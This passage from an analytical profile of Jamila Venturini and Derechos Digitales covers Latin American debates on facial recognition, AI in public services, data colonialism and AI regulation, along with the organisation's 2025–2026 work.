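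Carolina Martínez Elebi, who co-wrote the new survey, went further than Venturini had in 2021 by calling for a ban on facial recognition surveillance in public spaces. She told Brodersen that police could use targeted investigations, court orders and ordinary cameras instead. The Buenos Aires system was still suspended at the start of 2026, while new projects were advancing in Santa Fe, Mendoza and Quilmes.

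Paraguay is a recent example of a country where facial recognition was bought before it was debated. A company signed a $1.7 million agreement for facial recognition cameras at football stadiums in October 2023, months before the law that allowed them, according to *Con mi Cara No*, a campaign by TEDIC, a Paraguayan member of Al Sur. TEDIC's *Not with my face* describes three unsuccessful legal actions for information about the state's use of the technology, one in 2018 and two in 2023. Paraguay has had a data protection law since November 2025, but TEDIC does not expect it to take effect until late 2027.

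## Co-directing Derechos Digitales and working on artificial intelligence

On 1 September 2021 Venturini and J. Carlos Lara took over Derechos Digitales from María Paz Canales, a Chilean lawyer who had helped to found it. Derechos Digitales' announcement, *The Start of a New Cycle*, doesn't give the year, but *Maria Paz Canales*, a biography on the World Health Organization's site, lists her as executive director from 2017 to 2021.

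The only reason Derechos Digitales gave for having two directors was that it was growing and needed stronger decision-making at the top to carry out its mission quickly and effectively. Both directors were already managers there, and the organisation said its board had confidence in them. Their main goal was to deepen its regional work and bring a Latin American perspective to debates on technology policy.

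The announcement and the annual reports for 2022 and 2025 don't explain how Venturini and Lara divide the work. The two sign the opening message of each report together and jointly supervised several of the publications on AI, so it is often impossible to separate their positions. Canales was still on the team in 2022 and later joined Global Partners Digital, a civil society organisation that works with Derechos Digitales on UN negotiations.

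### The organisation today

Derechos Digitales lists 17 people on its team page, including the directors and one fellow. They come from nine countries, slightly fewer than the "over 10" in its description. The three board members are all from Chile. The team had 20 members in 2022, and four people left between March and August 2025, among them two research coordinators. The annual report doesn't explain the departures, but they matter because the group relies on research to influence policy.

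Wahnish reports in *Memoria anual Derechos Digitales 2025* that the organisation's income that year was just under 1.03 billion Chilean pesos, or roughly $1.1 million. It gave some of this to activists and small organisations through two funds, both of which had far more applicants than they could support.

| Fund in 2025 | Applications | Grants | Countries | Total awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
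| Rapid Response Fund, for emergencies | 77 | 16 | 10 | More than $90,000 |
| Digital Rights Fund, for longer projects | 118 | 9 | 8 | More than $40,000 |

The Rapid Response Fund may have produced the clearest result of the co-direction's early years. Derechos Digitales says its 2021 collaboration with ODIA, an Argentine group, contributed to the ruling against facial recognition in Buenos Aires. Other factors also influenced the judge's decision, but a small grant to the group that brought the case is a more direct link than most campaign groups can show.

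Derechos Digitales also belongs to more than 20 networks. They include Al Sur, whose money and research projects it helps manage, and the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, human rights groups and investors.

An undated OECD biography, *Jamila Rodrigues Venturini*, lists Venturini as a board member of the surveillance research network Lavits and a member of Tierra Común, a collective that opposes data colonialism. According to the biography, she is also working on a doctorate in social sciences at Unicamp, a university in Campinas, Brazil.

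### Artificial intelligence in public services

Venturini was studying AI before she became a director. In 2021 she and her colleague Patricio Velasco compared automated decision-making by public bodies in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay. In a passage that Derechos Digitales (2024) quoted, they objected to the word "intelligence" because it suggests that a machine has human-like autonomy and intentions. The wording matters because officials can more easily avoid blame for a decision if the public thinks the computer made it.

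She developed the argument with Canales in *A Feminist Lead Towards an Alternative Digital Future for Latin America*, an essay published by Bot Populi, probably in 2021 or 2022. They wrote that governments "mistake data for bodies", meaning that officials treat records of people as if they were the people. For example, when complaints of domestic violence fell early in the pandemic, governments including those of Colombia and Chile at first misread the decline. Many victims were shut in with their attackers and had no safe way to report them. A system trained on those complaints would have wrongly indicated that the danger had fallen.

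Venturini and Canales drew their main examples from welfare. The Argentine province of Salta used AI to predict which children would drop out of school or become pregnant as teenagers, and Chile adopted a similar programme to guide child protection. They objected that such systems invade privacy and can single families out for state intervention without their consent. In Venezuela, people had to provide biometric identification to get basic services, a type of requirement Venturini also criticised in her work on facial recognition.

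The essay gives good reasons for caution but little evidence of harm. It has no error rates for Salta or Chile and doesn't report what happened to the families. A government also can't help a child at risk if it doesn't know the child exists. Venturini and Canales partly accepted this, since they thought leaving people out of the data could make them as invisible as misrepresenting them. They wanted the affected communities to help decide what the state collects and why, and a wider range of people to design the systems.

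### Dependence on technology companies

The second half of the essay is about who owns the technology. Brazil led international resistance to American surveillance after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, but its universities later replaced national infrastructure with corporate cloud and communications services. Many local start-ups resold foreign products or copied foreign platforms' business models.

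The essay's best example of the harm this dependence can cause is Google's removal of Lunar, a menstrual and reproductive health app, from its Play Store. Google's rules banned sexual content but allowed nudity for educational purposes, yet Google treated Lunar's images of women's bodies as a violation. Venturini had already studied this kind of company power in her research on terms of service.

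Venturini and Canales saw an alternative in feminist groups that run their own infrastructure and teach women to protect themselves online. These projects show that people can build technology for purposes other than profit. The essay doesn't explain how the projects could grow large enough to serve a university or a health ministry, as the large companies that governments now buy from do.

Tech Policy Press also lists Venturini as a contributor. Her fullest recent statement to the press is an interview that she and Lara gave to the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) in April 2025, answering jointly. They said Latin America led the world in several areas, including the analysis of data colonialism and the effects of AI, but had too little influence on international decisions. They called technology a powerful tool that could improve lives or violate rights.

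They thought it was too easy to blame the rise of authoritarianism entirely on large technology companies, but naive to ignore the companies' role. They said the companies amplified ideologies and often sided with authoritarian leaders, whether by omission or through opaque algorithms and business models that rewarded polarisation. They wanted laws that put human rights and democracy above commercial interests. Derechos Digitales is a member of APC, and the interviewer did not press them on what such laws would cost or who would enforce them.

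### The 2024 workshop in Rio

A December 2024 report sets out a more detailed programme. Derechos Digitales and several partners, including Lavits and Tierra Común, had brought academics and activists to Rio de Janeiro for three days that August. Officials from UNESCO and the Inter-American human rights system also took part. Canada's International Development Research Centre supported the publication.

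*Inteligencia artificial, derechos humanos y justicia social* (Mendes, 2024) summarised the discussions. Gyssele Mendes is a Brazilian journalist and researcher who, like Venturini, belongs to Intervozes. Venturini edited the text, supervised it with Lara and wrote the preface with the academics Fernanda Bruno and Paola Ricaurte. The proposals are the group's, so the preface is the best guide to Venturini's own views.

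#### Data colonialism

The main text rarely refers to data colonialism, but much of its argument depends on the idea. Mendes wrote that transnational companies extract and sell data about every part of people's lives and feed it to AI systems without transparency or warning. The preface adds that AI also needs minerals, energy and water, and large numbers of workers to sort the data. Some of the minerals lie under Indigenous land, and many of the workers are women and migrants in insecure jobs. Venturini and her co-authors connected this to centuries of extraction in one of the world's most unequal regions.

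The comparison with colonialism is strongest for mining and labour, where one can identify who loses land, water or fair wages. It is weaker for data, because a company that copies someone's photographs leaves them with the originals, unlike a colonial power that took silver, and people often get a useful service in return. The better complaint is that users can't negotiate the exchange and that most of the profit goes abroad.

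Latin Americans build AI as well as supplying raw material for it. In *AI From the South*, Soares Seto interviewed Brazilian technology workers and described Brazil as a hub of AI development with links to extractive industries. If so, some of the companies that benefit from extraction may be Brazilian.

The preface also describes AI as statistical calculation that finds patterns and predicts behaviour, with little that is intelligent or artificial about it. This fairly describes the scoring systems Venturini studied in 2021, but it is a poor guide to what general-purpose models can do now. A policy based on it would underestimate both their uses and their dangers.

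#### Participation

Venturini and Lucía Camacho, a policy coordinator at Derechos Digitales, led the workshop's discussion of international forums on AI. Most of these forums are formally open to civil society, but travel costs and language barriers keep many activists away, and governments and large companies dominate the debate. Secret talks between states weaken the forums further. Participants proposed remote participation, more diverse leadership of UN meetings and public checks on whether governments keep their promises.

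Participants discussed Chile as a country that had consulted interested groups when it applied UNESCO's method for assessing whether countries are ready to use AI ethically. Those groups did not include civil society. A government can therefore report that it held a consultation even if it left out the people most likely to object.

#### Regulation

Participants thought existing rules focused too much on selling AI and too little on what it does. They preferred rules based on levels of risk, with particular caution about systems that make predictions about people. They also wanted people to have a right to question or refuse the use of AI, and a ban on algorithms that capture psychological and emotional data.

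They drew evidence from the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 136 countries. It found that 39% had a national AI policy or strategy, but only 43 countries had impact assessments. Thirty-three had frameworks on AI and work, and only seven of those were legally binding. Brazil, Uruguay and Chile scored highest in Latin America. Some participants doubted that a global index could capture local conditions, but that criticism applies less to the count of binding rules than to the overall scores.

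A few of the principles are difficult to apply. One is that economic development can't justify the use of AI. Taken literally, this would stop a government from treating jobs or income as a reason to use even a harmless system. But the workshop participants also wanted Latin American technology that would add value to the region's economies. Another principle is to avoid taking money from large technology companies to build AI for the common good. Mendes acknowledged that most of the alternative money came from philanthropy in richer countries, which leaves the region still dependent on foreign funders. Participants proposed a Latin American fund and grants lasting ten to 20 years.

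### Whether strict rules would hold the region back

Strict rules could deepen the dependence that Venturini wants to end. Google can pay for lawyers and impact assessments in every country, but a start-up in Recife may not be able to, so a law that is expensive to comply with could leave the market to foreign companies. Venturini and Canales had criticised local start-ups for using this argument to win lighter rules, but it could still be right even if it is self-serving.

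In 2023 the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard University, warned that severe measures such as banning innovation entirely would limit Latin America's ability to influence how new tools are designed and used. It wanted governments to respond to real risks, not hype or fear. Some people at the Rio workshop similarly worried about how excessive regulation would affect innovation.

The two sides are closer than they appear. The Berkman Klein Center also warned against inaction, and its first recommendation was that governments continue their AI policies with more public participation. Risk-based rules would exempt a translation app from the duties that apply to a system that predicts child abuse, which addresses much of the concern about small companies.

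Some advocates of development see regulation as an advantage. Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers* (2025) describes the region as a natural place to try out inclusive AI rules because it has few old systems to replace and a tradition of protecting social rights. According to Digital Watch's *AI regulation offers development opportunity for Latin America*, Eduardo Levy Yeyati, who wrote the Brookings paper, also found the region's efforts slow and fragmented. If so, strict AI laws can't explain much of the region's current weakness in AI, because few countries have them, but we can't infer from this what such laws would do in future.

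Derechos Digitales addressed the question in a 2025 study of regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under a regulator's supervision. The study compared AI sandboxes in Latin America and Europe. According to Wahnish's summary, it argued that the choice between regulation and innovation is a false one. Sandboxes do show that a government can supervise experiments without stopping them, but not that a strict general law would have no drawbacks.

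The other major argument for faster adoption is that AI could help people whom public services don't currently reach. Becker Castellaro, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) saw promise for civic engagement and economic development, though their paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Information Integrity*, is mostly about the risks to elections. Participants in the Rio workshop heard about Venezuelan journalists who used AI to preserve and process information of public interest during the country's crisis. Derechos Digitales has also looked for good uses. *Latin America in a Glimpse* (Vergara, 2024), a report that Venturini and Lara supervised, covers AI that social movements in the region are using and developing.

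The journalists' project differs from Salta because the journalists chose the tool for their own work and were not its targets. Judging a welfare system requires knowing whether it got help to families sooner than social workers did and how often it flagged the wrong families. Venturini and Canales didn't have those figures, and general claims about AI's promise don't supply them. Venturini's demand for transparency and consultation before deployment seems reasonable until a government publishes such results, but the case for keeping these systems out altogether is weaker.

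### Results in 2025

The biggest international process of the year was WSIS+20, the UN's 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, which had set shared goals for the internet. Derechos Digitales worked on it through a global coalition of digital rights groups and, with APC and two other members, organised a regional event on the summit's future.

The final text met two central demands of Derechos Digitales. It kept the principle that governments, companies, civil society and technical experts should all take part in running the internet, and it made the UN's Internet Governance Forum permanent. Many other groups had lobbied for the same outcome, so it is hard to say how much difference Derechos Digitales made. Venturini and Lara admitted in their annual message that the text left out many of the more ambitious proposals. The Global Digital Compact, a related UN agreement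 that covers AI, still has no binding way to make states act.

Derechos Digitales had a clearer role in guidance on digital gender violence, for which it led the research and consultations and which it published with the UN Population Fund (UNFPA). The guidance gives lawmakers six principles for protecting survivors and providing redress, and a companion study identifies common gaps in national laws. The team also spoke to Colombia's Congress about a bill on digital gender violence and to Chile's about regulating deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. The guidance is not binding, and the annual report doesn't say that either country had adopted its recommendations.

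Two cases at Meta's Oversight Board had more immediate effects. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, created the board to review its decisions about users' posts. In the first case, Meta had removed a political poem that criticised the Argentine government over the rights of women and LGBT people. The board reversed the removal after considering comments from Derechos Digitales and another group, Conectando Derechos. In the second, the board ordered Meta to remove a religious extremist group's post encouraging violence against an activist in Peru.

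Wahnish probably overstated the importance of the comments on the poem by saying they set a fundamental precedent for posts that mix art and politics. The board agreed with Derechos Digitales in both cases, but that doesn't prove the comments changed its mind, and it hears only a tiny share of disputes. Users got the kind of review that Venturini had found missing from most platform contracts in 2016, but from a body the company had set up.

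### Venturini's statements in 2026

Venturini's main published statement of 2026 is the message she and Lara wrote for the annual report, which Derechos Digitales (2026) also issued in English. It is darker than their 2022 message, which ended with hope for "a more just future". They wrote that governments were strongly supporting risky technologies while large companies gained power and showed little or no commitment to human rights. They also accused many of these companies of deep involvement in some of the gravest crimes against humanity. The message should name the companies and give evidence for this charge, but it does neither.

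They criticized a new intelligence law in Ecuador by repeating an argument from the work on facial recognition, that security is no excuse for violating people's privacy. Derechos Digitales had submitted a legal opinion to the country's Constitutional Court in support of a challenge to the law, but the annual report doesn't mention a ruling.

In October Derechos Digitales (2026) announced that Venturini would speak at two sessions on 4 November in Fortaleza, Brazil, before the main programme of the regional Internet Governance Forum. One was a panel for the 15th anniversary of the Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of governments that promotes human rights online. The other, which Derechos Digitales organised with APC, was about how Latin America and the Caribbean could influence global AI governance, including the UN's new dialogue on the subject. Derechos Digitales represents civil society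 on the forum's multi-stakeholder committee, so it has more access to these discussions than most of the groups whose exclusion it criticises.
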